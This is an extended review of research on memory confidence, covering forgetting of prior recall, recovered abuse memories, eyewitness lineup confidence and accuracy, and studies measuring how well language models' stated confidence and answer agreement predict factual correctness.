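The students rarely had a false memory of failing. They said they had tried and failed to recall only 3% of the words they had in fact recalled with a different cue, compared with 17% of the words they had really failed to recall. If a word was equally likely to belong to either group, a report of trying and failing would be right about 85% of the time. This estimate is rough because it is based on about 70 real failures by twelve students. Still, someone who remembers struggling to recall an event, and can say when, offers better evidence of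 forgetting than someone who has no memory of thinking about it.

#### Confidence in a denial

TW was sure she had not remembered the abuse. In Arnold's sixth experiment, twelve students rated their confidence in each judgement on a six-point scale. After a changed cue, they wrongly denied earlier recall 120 times, and rated 62% of these denials in the upper half of the scale. This shows that the students weren't just saying "no" whenever they were unsure, though it isn't overwhelming certainty, since half of the possible ratings were in that range.

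The students' confidence was still informative. After a changed cue, they remembered 63% of their earlier recalls overall, 70% where their confidence was in the upper half, and 80% where they chose one of the top two ratings. With the same cue, the figures were 90%, 95% and 98%. Even at the top two ratings, a changed cue raised the share of forgotten recalls from 2% to 20%. A confident denial deserves more trust than a hesitant one, but how much more depends on whether the person used to think of the event differently, which she may not notice.

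### Why people forget their earlier recalls

In *A Brief Overview of Research into the Forgot-It-All-Along Effect*, Anthony and Janssen (2023) say that researchers have worked hard to show that the effect is robust but have paid little attention to its causes. They discuss three possible causes, which could all contribute at the same time.

The best supported explanation is encoding specificity, the principle that a cue works better the more closely it matches how someone thought about a thing when they stored it. Recalling "palm" is itself an event that a student can store in memory. If she was thinking of a tree when she recalled it, "hand" is a poor cue for that event, although it is an excellent cue for the word on the original list. She can therefore recall the word easily but forget that she recalled it five minutes earlier.

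If this is right, presenting the earlier cue again should sometimes bring back the memory of the earlier recall. Arnold and Lindsay tested this in their 2005 follow-up and found that it sometimes did, so at least some of the forgotten recalls were still in memory but inaccessible without that cue.

Another possible explanation is a source-monitoring error. A memory of recalling an event contains much of the same material as a memory of the event itself, so people can mistake an earlier recollection for part of the original experience. Arnold prefers a related account, in which people infer whether they have recalled something before from how familiar it feels. A changed cue makes the word feel less familiar, and the student wrongly attributes this to not having recalled it before. Arnold suggests that people with recovered memories may make a similar inference from surprise. A woman shocked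 by a memory that clashes with her beliefs about her past may explain the shock by concluding that she had forgotten the event for years.

People may also remember an earlier occasion but misjudge when it happened. Merckelbach, Smeets and colleagues (2006), in *I haven't thought about this for years!*, asked undergraduates whether they had vivid memories of various childhood events. An hour later in one study, and two weeks later in another, the students estimated how recently they had thought about those events and some new ones. They misdated a non-trivial share of the memories they had been asked about earlier. Misdating can hardly explain the results with "palm", because both tests took place in one session, but it could easily lead someone to say sincerely that they hadn't thought about an event for years.

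### People who report recovered memories

In a third study, Merckelbach and colleagues gave the childhood questionnaires to women who said they had recovered memories of sexual abuse and to women who said they had always remembered theirs. When asked an hour later how much they had remembered, the women with recovered memories underestimated it more than the others did.

Geraerts and colleagues (2006), in *Forgetting of Prior Remembering in Persons Reporting Recovered Memories of Childhood Sexual Abuse*, repeated the "palm" experiment with 57 people who reported recovered memories of abuse, 69 who reported continuous ones and 68 who reported no abuse. All three groups were more likely to forget having recalled a word when its cue had changed, and the recovered-memory group forgot the most, by about 0.6 standard deviations. The groups didn't differ when the cue stayed the same. They also correctly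 said "no" to untested words equally often, so the recovered-memory group's result wasn't due to a greater tendency to say "no".

This result fits Schooler's explanation, but it can be interpreted in more than one way. People who easily lose track of earlier remembering may be more likely to conclude that an accurate memory was once lost. They may instead be poor at source monitoring in general, which could make them prone to both this error and false memories.

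Geraerts and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive Mechanisms Underlying Recovered-Memory Experiences of Childhood Sexual Abuse*, found evidence against the idea that one general weakness explains both why people form false memories and why they forget having remembered something before. They compared women who had recovered memories spontaneously with women who had done so gradually in suggestive therapy. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Differences in Recovered Memories of Childhood Sexual Abuse*, the study had 120 women, including some who had always remembered their abuse and some who had never been abused. The therapy group was unusually susceptible to false memories on a word-list test but did not underestimate earlier remembering, whereas the spontaneous group underestimated earlier remembering but was not unusually susceptible to false memories. If poor source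 monitoring caused both errors, the same women should have tended to make both.

These results do not confirm any individual memory. The researchers sorted people by what they said in an interview, and a tendency to forget having recalled "palm" earlier is at most indirect evidence about whether abuse took place. It is also possible that some participants really had been unable to remember their abuse.

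Geraerts also withdrew a different paper on recovered memories, published in 2008, after a long dispute with her co-authors. *Bad memory repressed sexual abuse memory paper retracted for data inconsistencies* (Retraction Watch, 2013) reports that they had found that the final sample left out some participants and included new ones without explanation. Merckelbach was among the co-authors who raised the concerns. Investigations found errors but made no finding of misconduct against her. The retraction did not cover the 2006 and 2009 studies. But the evidence that people with recovered memories show a larger effect comes from overlapping teams, so it is less secure than the evidence for the basic effect. A replication by unconnected researchers would be valuable.

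### From word lists to childhood memories

Janssen, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating remembering 'remembering'*, replicated the basic effect with Arnold's neutral sentences. They also tested positive and negative sentences, since a recovered memory often involves a change in how painful an event seems. Emotional tone made no clear difference, although they warn that their samples may have been too small to detect one.

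Arnold and Lindsay were cautious about generalizing their results. Remembering the word "palm" isn't surprising, and students would hardly have wondered whether they had recalled it before if no one had asked. The change of cue was also slight compared with a change from "awkward" to "abuse". A larger change might produce a larger effect, but experiments with word lists can't test that.

Studies of real memories narrow the gap. In their second experiment in 2006, Geraerts and colleagues asked people about 25 common childhood experiences, such as being home alone, in three sessions two months apart. For some events, participants had to focus on the pleasant side in one session and the unpleasant side in another. A person might first describe enjoying the freedom of being home alone, and later describe feeling lonely. Participants were more likely to forget having described an event two months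 earlier if they had focused on its other emotional side that time. The effect was again strongest in the recovered-memory group.

Abenavoli and Henkel (2008), in *Remembering when we last remembered our childhood experiences*, asked adults aged 18 to 20 and 63 to 89 to recall childhood events while concentrating on emotional or perceptual details. Several weeks later, people in both age groups sometimes said they had gone months or years without thinking of events they had described in the study. The older adults were less accurate. A reminder of the context reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

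These experiments come much closer to everyday life, but they still concern ordinary events, delays of at most a few months, and recall that a researcher requested. They also test memory for one particular occasion, whereas TW had told her husband several times. If she had a 46% chance of forgetting each conversation, independently of the others, she would have only about a 10% chance of forgetting all three of three conversations. But the chances probably weren't independent. If she always spoke of the incident in the same flat way, a new and painful understanding of it could have made every conversation equally hard to recall. No experiment has yet reproduced that situation, so the laboratory effect makes TW's mistake understandable but doesn't show that such mistakes are common.

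These experiments give good reason to distrust surveys that ask adults whether there was ever a time when they did not remember their abuse. Arnold cites studies in which between 16% and 77% said yes. The question is ambiguous, because people may say yes if they merely avoided thinking about the abuse. Their answers may also depend on what they did beforehand. Read and Lindsay found that people who spent time trying to remember more about an ordinary event, such as their high-school graduation, became more likely to report that they had once remembered less. A person who has spent weeks talking about her childhood in therapy may reach the same conclusion about abuse she had never forgotten.

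The same problem affects research unrelated to trauma. Harry Bahrick studied how well people retain the Spanish they learned at school. His participants rarely reported having practised it since, and he concluded that practice had little influence. Arnold points out that they may have forgotten some of their practice, because sitting in a laboratory years later is a poor cue for remembering the occasions when they used the language.

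## Studies of confidence and accuracy in human memory

Students who forgot having recalled "palm" were often fairly sure that they had not recalled it, but their confidence still helped to separate right judgements from wrong ones. Psychologists have studied confidence far more often in memories of events and facts than in memories of earlier recall, largely because courts depend on eyewitnesses. By the late 1980s, many had concluded that a confident witness is hardly more likely to be right than a hesitant one. Studies with better lineups and statistics have since found a stronger link between confidence and accuracy for one kind of memory test, though researchers disagree about how far these findings apply to real cases.

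### Early eyewitness studies

In *Eyewitness Accuracy and Confidence* (1989), Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth showed 96 Stanford undergraduates slides of a car hitting a pedestrian. The students then answered two-choice questions about the slides and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 (pure guess) to 10 (absolutely sure). They got 63% of the answers right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, averaged 0.14 across different students answering the same question and 0.17 across a single student's answers to different questions. A student's confident answers were therefore only slightly more likely to be right than that student's hesitant ones.

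The two-answer format explains part of this weakness. Someone who knows 26% of the answers and guesses the rest will get 63% right, because half of her guesses will be correct. Even if she could tell exactly which answers were guesses, her confidence and accuracy would correlate at only about 0.45. The Stanford students' correlation was still well below that.

Correlations between confidence and accuracy are higher when people produce their own answers. Luna and Martín-Luengo (2012), in *Confidence–Accuracy Calibration with General Knowledge and Eyewitness Memory Cued Recall Questions*, showed 53 students a film clip of a bank robbery, then asked them 40 general-knowledge questions and 40 about the clip. Within each person, the rank correlation averaged about 0.83 for general knowledge and 0.63 for the robbery. After the researchers excluded two very easy questions, the students did about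 equally well on both sets, but they were more confident about the robbery, specifically in their wrong answers. Luna and Martín-Luengo suggest that people fill gaps in memory with what usually happens in a robbery, and that these details feel right because they are typical.

Witnesses who describe an event freely can leave out whatever they doubt. In *Using metamemory measures and memory tests to estimate eyewitness free recall performance*, Saraiva, Hope and colleagues cite correlations of around 0.60 between confidence and accuracy from studies of free recall.

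### Memories of public events

Many people have a vivid memory of where they were when they heard shocking news, which psychologists call a flashbulb memory. Researchers can test these memories by asking people to write down the circumstances within days and asking again much later. This measures consistency rather than accuracy. But if the two accounts conflict, at least one must be wrong, and the earlier one is usually safer to trust.

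For *Phantom Flashbulbs*, Neisser and Harsch (1992) questioned students the morning after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986. More than two and a half years later, 44 of them answered again. Their later accounts averaged 2.95 on a scale from 0 to 7 for agreement with the first, and eleven students scored zero. Their average confidence was 4.17 out of 5. One student first wrote about hearing the news in a religion class but later remembered seeing it on television with a roommate.

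Talarico and Rubin (2003), in *Confidence, Not Consistency, Characterizes Flashbulb Memories*, added a comparison with ordinary memories. On 12 September 2001, they asked 54 students how they had heard about the previous day's attacks, and about an everyday event from the days before. They tested the students again after 1, 6 or 32 weeks. Both kinds of memory became less consistent at about the same rate, but the students' belief that their memories were accurate declined only for the everyday event.

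The mistakes can last for years. Hirst and colleagues (2015) first surveyed people across the United States within a week of the September 11 attacks and last surveyed them almost ten years later. People forgot a good deal in the first year and little after that, but their confidence stayed high. If someone's account of how they heard the news had changed, they were more likely to repeat the new version in later surveys than to return to the original.

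These studies give strong evidence of overconfidence but weaker evidence about discrimination. Talarico and Rubin come closest to testing discrimination, since their students trusted one kind of memory more than another without recalling it more consistently.

### Confidence at a first lineup

In a police lineup, a witness looks for the culprit among several faces. One belongs to the suspect, and the others belong to "fillers", people the police know to be innocent. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argue that confidence is a very good guide to accuracy at a witness's first lineup, provided that police follow five rules:

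- The lineup has only one suspect.
- The suspect doesn't stand out.
- The police warn the witness that the culprit may not be there.
- The officer in charge doesn't know which person is the suspect.
- The officer records the witness's confidence immediately.

A reanalysis covered experiments in which people watched a staged crime and then saw a lineup designed to be fair. Fifteen of these experiments used a confidence scale from 0 to 100. When witnesses picked the suspect with a confidence of 90 or more, the suspect was the culprit 97.1% of the time on average, and no experiment fell below 94%. At a confidence of 20 or less, the average was 63.7%. Random picking would have given about 50%, because around half of the lineups contained the culprit.

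#### Why the correlations were low

Many of the older studies reported only the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which depends on how widely witnesses' confidence varies. Suppose 100 witnesses are perfectly calibrated, and ten are 50% confident, eighty are 70% confident and ten are 90% confident. Seventy of them are right, including nine of the ten most confident, but the correlation is only 0.20. If fifty witnesses were 50% confident and fifty were 90% confident, 70 would still be right and calibration would still be perfect, but the correlation would be 0.44.

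In an experiment by Brewer and Wells, the correlations between confidence and accuracy were only 0.32 and 0.36 for the two people whom witnesses had to identify. Yet witnesses who picked someone were right 27% of the time at the lowest confidence level and 85% of the time at the highest.

That 85% is lower than Wixted and Wells's 97% mainly because Wixted and Wells leave out witnesses who picked a filler. Police know that a filler is innocent, so picking one won't send anyone to trial. A large online experiment by Ayala and colleagues shows how much leaving out these witnesses matters. The table gives percentages for the experiment's lineups that showed all six faces at once, calculated from the counts reprinted in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (Wixted and Mickes, 2025).

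| Confidence | Culprits among all the people witnesses picked | Culprits among the suspects they picked |
|---|---|---|
| 0–60 | 33% | 80% |
| 70–80 | 57% | 92% |
| 90–100 | 86% | 98% |

The right-hand column is the relevant one for a jury, which hears only about suspects. The middle column is a better measure of how far people can trust their own memories. Accuracy rises steeply with confidence there too, but about one in seven very confident witnesses picked the wrong person. In the right-hand column, the correlation between the three confidence levels and accuracy is only 0.26, because nearly all of those witnesses were right and there is little variation for confidence to explain.

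#### Evidence from real investigations

Researchers can't know for certain who is guilty in a real lineup, but they can estimate witnesses' accuracy from how often they pick fillers. In a fair lineup, mistaken witnesses should pick an innocent suspect about as often as any one filler. In a Houston Police Department study of 348 lineups, highly confident witnesses picked the suspect 72 times and one of the five fillers 17 times. Wixted and Wells infer that about three of the 72 suspects (17 divided by 5) were innocent, which makes the confident identifications about 96% accurate. A fuller statistical model estimated accuracy at 97% for highly confident witnesses and around 50% for those with low confidence.

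The estimates depend on the fairness of the lineups. The researchers checked this in a random sample of 30 lineups. People who had seen only a description of the culprit picked the suspect 18% of the time, close to the 17% expected by chance.

### How often real cases meet the conditions

Critics accept much of the laboratory evidence but question how much a court can conclude from it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, which summarises replies to the 2017 report, Loftus and Greenspan found that police follow some of the recommended procedures more consistently than others. They asked how to interpret a lineup that meets only some of the conditions. In 2001, no American jurisdiction used officers who didn't know which person was the suspect to run lineups, but by 2017 eight states required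 it by law.

Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017) warn that although confidence is informative when police meet all five conditions, it may still be informative when they miss one. *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups* supports this point with records from two American law enforcement agencies. In a showup, police present a single person to the witness, without fillers. Confident identifications in these records tended to occur in cases with stronger evidence of other kinds. However, the strength of that evidence did not differ meaningfully between moderate and high confidence, and other evidence is an imperfect measure of guilt.

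Sauer, Palmer and Brewer (2019) raise another objection in *Pitfalls in using eyewitness confidence*. They accept the claims of very high accuracy as averages, but argue that the claims may mislead a court judging one identification. Accuracy can vary a lot around an average. In an experiment by Colloff and colleagues with fair lineups, high-confidence identifications were only about 86% accurate, and Wixted and Wells could find no obvious reason why accuracy wasn't higher.

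Several recent papers suggest that poor viewing conditions make confident witnesses less accurate, but Wixted and Mickes disagree. In Ayala's experiment, the simulated distance to the culprit ranged from 10 to 210 feet. At long distances, far fewer witnesses were highly confident, but those few were still very accurate. The Houston data were consistent with this. Wixted and Mickes say it is still unclear whether the pattern holds in extremely bad conditions.

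Accuracy also depends on how often police put the right person in the lineup. Most experiments include the culprit half the time, but the model of the Houston data estimated that only 35% of suspects were guilty. Using data from another experiment, Wixted and Wells calculate that at the 35% rate, a high-confidence identification would be right about 90% of the time and a low-confidence one 63%. If only one suspect in ten were guilty, a high-confidence identification would be right about two thirds of the time.

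In a national survey, more than a third of American investigators thought they could put someone in a lineup without any evidence against them. Researchers examined 306 lineups from Northern California and found no prior evidence against the suspect in 40% of them and minimal evidence in another 30%.

### What people base their confidence on

People judge whether a memory is accurate by signs such as how quickly it comes to mind, how familiar it feels and how detailed it is, because they can't compare it with the original event. These signs usually correlate with accuracy, but each can change for reasons unrelated to whether the memory is right.

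The students in Smith and colleagues' study answered slightly faster when they were right, with a correlation of only −0.09 between response time and accuracy. The correlation between response time and confidence was three times as large, at −0.27. If the students used speed to judge their answers, they relied on it too much.

Kelley and Lindsay (1993), in *Remembering Mistaken for Knowing*, directly varied how easily answers came to mind. Before a general-knowledge test, people read a list that included correct answers to some of the questions and plausible wrong answers to others, such as "Hickok" for Buffalo Bill's surname (Cody). Reading an answer made people more likely to give it on the test, and they gave it more quickly and with more confidence, even when it was wrong. The wrong answer came easily because they had just seen it, but they took the ease as a sign that they knew it.

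Familiarity can mislead people in the same way. Chandler (1994), in *Studying related pictures can reduce accuracy, but increase confidence*, reports 14 experiments with photographs of nature. She cut each scene, such as a view of a lake, into three similar pictures, A, B and C. Participants studied A and later had to choose between A and C. For some scenes, they had also studied B. In one experiment, studying B reduced accuracy from 82% to 74% but raised median confidence from 3.9 to 4.25 on a six-point scale. Studying B made the whole scene more familiar but didn't help people tell A from C.

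Across the experiments, familiarity increased confidence most for wrong choices, which made confidence a less reliable sign of accuracy. Even so, 95% of the participants were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

Detail can also mislead, because people can produce it themselves. Wixted and Wells cite research in which imagining a childhood event that never happened made people more confident that it had. They also describe an experiment in which witnesses became more confident after being told to prepare for cross-examination. This is probably because going over a memory makes it more vivid and easier to retrieve, whether or not it is true.

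### How feedback creates false certainty

In the 1980s, Jennifer Thompson looked at photographs of possible suspects after a man raped her. She hesitated for nearly five minutes before she picked Ronald Cotton and said, "I think this is the guy". The police encouraged her, and by the trial in 1985 she was certain. Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. In 2000, Thompson wrote that she remembered being completely confident from the start.

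Experiments have reproduced both parts of her mistake. Researchers tell some witnesses who picked the wrong person something like "Good, you identified the suspect", then ask all of these witnesses how confident they were *when they made the choice*. Steblay, Wells and Douglass combined many such experiments in a 2014 analysis and found that the comment raised reported confidence by about one standard deviation. Witnesses who heard it also said they had a better view of the culprit and paid more attention.

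The comment raises the confidence of mistaken witnesses more than that of accurate ones, which makes the two harder to tell apart. Asking witnesses to discount it doesn't seem promising. Most said the comment had not affected them, but their confidence had risen as much as that of witnesses who admitted it had influenced them.

An officer can also give feedback without realising it. Garrioch and Brimacombe told some volunteers running a lineup which person was supposedly the culprit, although the real culprit was absent. Witnesses who picked that person were much more confident than witnesses whose lineup was run by someone with no such expectation. All the volunteers believed they had given no feedback, and 95% of the witnesses believed they had received none.

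This helps explain why wrongful convictions led people to distrust confidence as a sign of accuracy. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett studied DNA exonerations involving mistaken identification and found that the witnesses had all been highly confident at trial, but most had been unsure at first. Jurors are more likely to believe a confident witness, and Chandler cites evidence that high confidence leads jurors to ignore circumstances that would make a witness less accurate.

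### When the most confident answers are wrong

People can also be more confident in wrong answers than in right ones when nobody has interfered with their memories. In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (2008), the psychologist Asher Koriat used questions with two possible answers and found that people are more confident when they choose the answer most others choose, whether or not it is correct. Confident answers are therefore more accurate than hesitant ones on questions that most people get right, but less accurate on questions that most people get wrong.

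Koriat's explanation, developed in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (2012), is that people draw on a small sample of the clues in their memory. They choose the answer that most of the clues favour, and their confidence reflects how strongly the clues agree. People with similar experiences have similar clues, so they tend to be more confident when they choose the popular answer.

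When people are asked whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia, many of the clues in their minds may point to Sydney because it is larger and more famous. Suppose that 70% do, and that each person draws three clues at random and goes with the majority. Then 78% of people will choose Sydney. For 37% of people, all three clues will agree. These people will be the most confident, and 93% of them will be wrong. Among those whose clues are split two to one, 70% will be wrong. If 70% of the clues pointed to the correct answer instead, 93% of the most confident group would be right.

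These numbers are invented, but they show how one process can make confidence a good guide to accuracy on most questions and a bad one on a few. A researcher who includes many misleading questions will therefore find a weak relationship between confidence and accuracy, even if people judge their memories in the usual way. A similar problem may arise in language models with errors that many texts repeat.

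An unfair lineup can mislead in much the same way. Colloff and colleagues showed people a culprit with a distinctive feature, such as a black eye. When only the suspect in the lineup had that feature, high-confidence identifications were about 66% accurate, compared with 86% in fair lineups. Witnesses recognised a feature they had seen, but it was poor evidence that the suspect was the culprit.

Michael McAlister spent 29 years in prison for a sexual assault committed by a man who looked strikingly like him. Police had found McAlister through a sketch based on the victim's description, so he was likely to resemble her memory of the attacker whether or not he was guilty. When police find a suspect this way, Wixted and Wells recommend choosing lineup fillers who also resemble the sketch.

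### When human confidence is informative

The best evidence for trusting confidence comes from adults taking their first memory test, before anyone has told them whether they are right. This evidence includes older adults, according to *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses*. Confidence expressed in words rather than numbers, such as "I'm absolutely sure", was also informative when police used good procedures, according to a 2021 study summarised in Palo Alto University's *Making Determinations About the Accuracy of Eyewitnesses’ Identifications of Criminal Suspects*. Confidence is less reliable in children of about 13 or younger, and in witnesses who say that the culprit isn't in the lineup.

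Low confidence at a first lineup is useful under a wider range of conditions than high confidence. An unfair lineup or an officer who helps the witness choose can make a mistaken witness sure, but if a witness remains unsure despite such help, there is good reason to doubt the identification. Wixted and Wells therefore treat initial doubt as a warning even when police have ignored the recommended procedures. A hesitant witness may still be right, and Luna and Martín-Luengo found that 12% of the answers people gave with zero confidence were correct.

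Certainty expressed later is much harder to interpret. Jane Doe's certainty came after she had discussed the allegations with other people and watched the tapes, so the accuracy of confident witnesses at a first lineup is no reason to trust it.

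## Tests of language models' stated confidence in facts

Human confidence is most informative on a first attempt, before anyone has said whether the answer is right, and researchers can test a language model under the same conditions. They switch off web search, so the model can use only what it learned in training, and ask a question with a short answer, such as what Buffalo Bill's surname was. The model might answer "Cody" and put its confidence at 95%. It can give that figure in the same reply, or in response to a second request that shows it the answer and asks how likely it is to be correct. The researchers repeat this for hundreds of questions, mark the answers against a key, and calculate the model's calibration and discrimination.

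Some tests of this kind don't measure recall. On a multiple-choice exam with ten options, a model can get about 10% right by guessing, and can sometimes use partial knowledge to rule out wrong options. In mathematics, a wrong answer often comes from a faulty step rather than a missing fact. Many studies of confidence use such questions, or mix them with factual ones, so their results may not apply to recalled facts.

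### The first studies

In 2022, Stephanie Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, an early large language model, to express calibrated uncertainty in words. Their questions were arithmetic, so the study is weak evidence about recall. The same year, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues showed models their own proposed answers, asked whether each was true, and recorded the probability the models assigned to the token "True". According to *Not One Belief* (2026), which reviews both studies, this probability was fairly well calibrated in large models on many tasks. Kadavath's team also had models predict whether they knew the answer to a question, without showing them a proposed answer.

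Katherine Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that chat models' stated confidence can be better calibrated than their token probabilities. Miao Xiong and colleagues then compared many ways of asking models for their confidence. According to Meyer and colleagues' summary of this work, models were usually overconfident, the wording of the request made a large difference, and no way of asking was best in every case. SimpleQA, released in 2024, contains short factual questions that its creators selected because models got them wrong.

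Overconfidence and sensitivity to wording are still easy to find in small models. In stronger models, stated confidence can now be a good guide to which recalled facts are right, and some of these models have become much more willing to decline a question.

### Small models that are nearly always sure

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five open models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam that tests academic knowledge and reasoning, with ten options per question. They used 500 questions in each of several wordings. The models got between 16% and 29% right, but their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy, so it must have been between about 85% and 98%.

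Token probabilities on the same questions were much less inflated than stated confidence. For Llama 3.2 3B, their calibration error was 0.09, compared with 0.63 for stated confidence. For Gemma 3 4B, both were badly calibrated, with errors of 0.50 for token probabilities and 0.78 for stated confidence.

On four easier tests, stated confidence was often no worse calibrated than token probabilities, but this doesn't mean the models judged their answers better there. Qwen2.5 7B got about 90% right on one of these tests, a science exam, so it would look well calibrated there even if it reported 90% every time. Karmakar and Chatterjee's main results concern calibration, so they don't show whether the models gave even slightly higher numbers to their right answers than to their wrong ones.

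Other evidence suggests that small models' stated confidence often doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state close to the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. If a model gives the same top score to 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, most pairs of one right and one wrong answer are tied, and its AUROC must lie between 0.495 and 0.505.

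*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports both measures for a test of recall. Llama 3.1 8B answered trivia questions and stated its confidence after reasoning step by step. Its calibration error of 0.11 seems fairly low, but its AUROC of 0.56 was barely better than chance.

### Token probabilities for known facts

*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) measured token probability on facts alone, using 7,731 facts, each with a fixed set of possible answers. To test whether the model knows where Balach Marri died, for example, the software calculates the probability of the whole sentence "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan", does the same with "Iran" and the other candidates, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The model's answer is the candidate with the highest value, and that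 value is its confidence.

The tested models had at most 12 billion parameters, and most were overconfident. Within the same family, larger models were better calibrated. In the Gemma 3 family, calibration error fell from 0.40 with 270 million parameters to 0.19 with 12 billion. In the Qwen3.5 family, it fell from 0.25 with 0.8 billion parameters to 0.11 with 9 billion.

Kissling and colleagues reduced the error without changing the model. Subtracting the probability of the second most likely answer from that of the most likely one lowered Gemma 3 12B's error to 0.12 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.09 to 0.04. This works partly because it lowers every score, which helps correct overconfidence. Phrasing each fact in five ways and averaging the results lowered Gemma 3 12B's error further, to 0.05.

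The gain from averaging is harder to interpret. Kissling and colleagues say they kept the answer with the lowest probability when the five phrasings led to different answers. Such answers are probably wrong more often than the others, and they get low scores, so calibration can improve even if the scores are no better at predicting whether the model's preferred answer is right.

*Truth in Contrast* (2026) describes a second method, which compares a claim's probability when the surrounding text presents it as factual with its probability when the text presents it as non-factual. Anything that makes a sentence more likely under both conditions, such as common words, tends to cancel out. The method improved calibration substantially but discriminated only about as well as the best competing method. In languages with little training text, every method discriminated poorly, so good calibration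 was of little practical use.

### Stated confidence against sampling agreement

Ghosh and colleagues found that agreement among a model's sampled answers separated right answers from wrong ones better than its stated confidence did, while Meyer and colleagues found the reverse. Ghosh and colleagues tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on six sets of 500 questions. Three sets tested recall, with questions about famous subjects, questions about obscure subjects and hard factual questions from SimpleQA. The other three tested mathematics. They measured agreement across ten sampled answers to each question.

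Their main comparison mixes recall and mathematics. Giving every answer a confidence of 28%, the models' average accuracy, would produce a Brier score of 0.202. Stated confidence had a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.171, and agreement had a score of 0.147. Most of the difference between stated confidence and agreement comes from agreement's resolution, which was twice as high, but agreement also used about ten times as much computing.

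The low calibration error that Ghosh and colleagues report for stated confidence seems to come largely from rescaling. When they asked for a number from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, which is far too confident for models that are usually wrong. Before the comparison, they corrected the scores separately for each model and question set, after which the scores rarely exceeded 50%. This correction also incorporates each set's difficulty into the scores. Some of the resolution of both signals may therefore come from separating easy sets from hard ones, rather than right answers from wrong ones within a set.

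Meyer and colleagues used trivia questions to test only recall, in two much stronger models. DeepSeek Flash got 91% right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 92%. The table shows how each signal performed.

| Signal | DeepSeek Flash: calibration error | DeepSeek Flash: AUROC | Sonnet 5: calibration error | Sonnet 5: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
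| Confidence stated in a second request | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.96 |
| Agreement with three extra answers | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| Average of first and third signals | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

Averaging agreement with stated confidence seemed to help DeepSeek Flash a little and hurt Sonnet 5, but the test was too small to show a reliable effect either way.

The results of the second request show that a capable model can be poorly calibrated and still discriminate between right and wrong answers. When DeepSeek Flash was given its own answer again and estimated the chance that it was true, its average estimate was 78%, well below its accuracy. It had become underconfident but still ranked its right answers above its wrong ones most of the time.

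#### Why the two studies disagree

Agreement's AUROC was limited partly by wrong answers that all three extra samples repeated. A right answer can at best tie with one of these, and a tie counts as half a win. DeepSeek Flash repeated four of its nine errors this way, so agreement could reach an AUROC of at most (5 + 4 × 0.5) / 9, or 0.78, and it reached 0.77. Sonnet 5 repeated two of its eight errors, which put its limit at 0.88. Agreement fell further below the limit for Sonnet 5 than for DeepSeek Flash because some of Sonnet 5's right answers varied too.

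Ten samples would break some of those ties. If a model gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time, three extra samples will all repeat it in 51% of cases, but ten will do so in only 11%. Extra samples hardly help if the model gives the wrong answer 99% of the time, because all ten will still repeat it in 90% of cases.

The two sets of models probably also made different kinds of errors. A small model that has learned nothing about an obscure person has to guess, and its guesses vary, so low agreement reveals them. Wrong answers in mathematics also vary, because mistakes can occur at different steps. A model that gets 91% of trivia questions right rarely has to guess, and its remaining errors are more likely to be false associations that it retrieves every time. The errors that Meyer and colleagues found included a wrong claim about where the ambulance originated and a mistake about a boxer.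 Koriat's account predicts the same kind of consistent error in people who are asked whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia.

Stated confidence differed even more between the studies than agreement did. The small Qwen2.5 models stated a confidence of 90 or more for nearly every answer, so agreement didn't have to be very good to separate right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did. DeepSeek Flash and Sonnet 5 stated lower confidence for most of their errors. Agreement still separated their right and wrong answers moderately well, but their stated confidence was a much better signal.

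Ghosh and colleagues conclude that agreement among a model's sampled answers is the most informative signal they measured. Relying on agreement makes sense for small models on hard questions, but asking the model how confident it is seems to work better for strong models on familiar facts. The studies differ in models, questions, number of samples and rescaling, so we can't tell from them how much each difference contributes. It would help to test a strong model on obscure questions, sampling ten answers to each.

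#### Longer answers

People often ask language models for several facts at once, as when they request a short biography. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of twenty people, with a confidence for each claim, and checked the claims against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 83 of the 100 claims, contradicted 5, and didn't settle the other 12. Average confidence was 92% for the supported claims and 83% for the contradicted ones, and confidence separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.88.

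Five errors are too few for a precise estimate. Still, a reader who saw 83% confidence beside a claim would probably not suspect that it was false, and one of the five errors had a confidence of at least 90%. The errors stand out only when compared with the other claims.

### How the wording of the request changes the number

Someone who uses a confidence score usually has to choose a cutoff, for example by checking every answer scored below 80%. When Meyer and colleagues reworded their request for a score, the scores shifted slightly, which moved between 4% and 9% of answers across the 80% line, depending on the model and the wording. In one version, they asked for the chance that the answer was wrong and subtracted the reply from one.

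Rewording changed discrimination as well, but in no consistent direction. The same paraphrase raised DeepSeek Flash's AUROC from 0.92 to 0.94 and lowered Sonnet 5's from 0.96 to 0.93. With so few errors per model, these changes could easily be due to chance.

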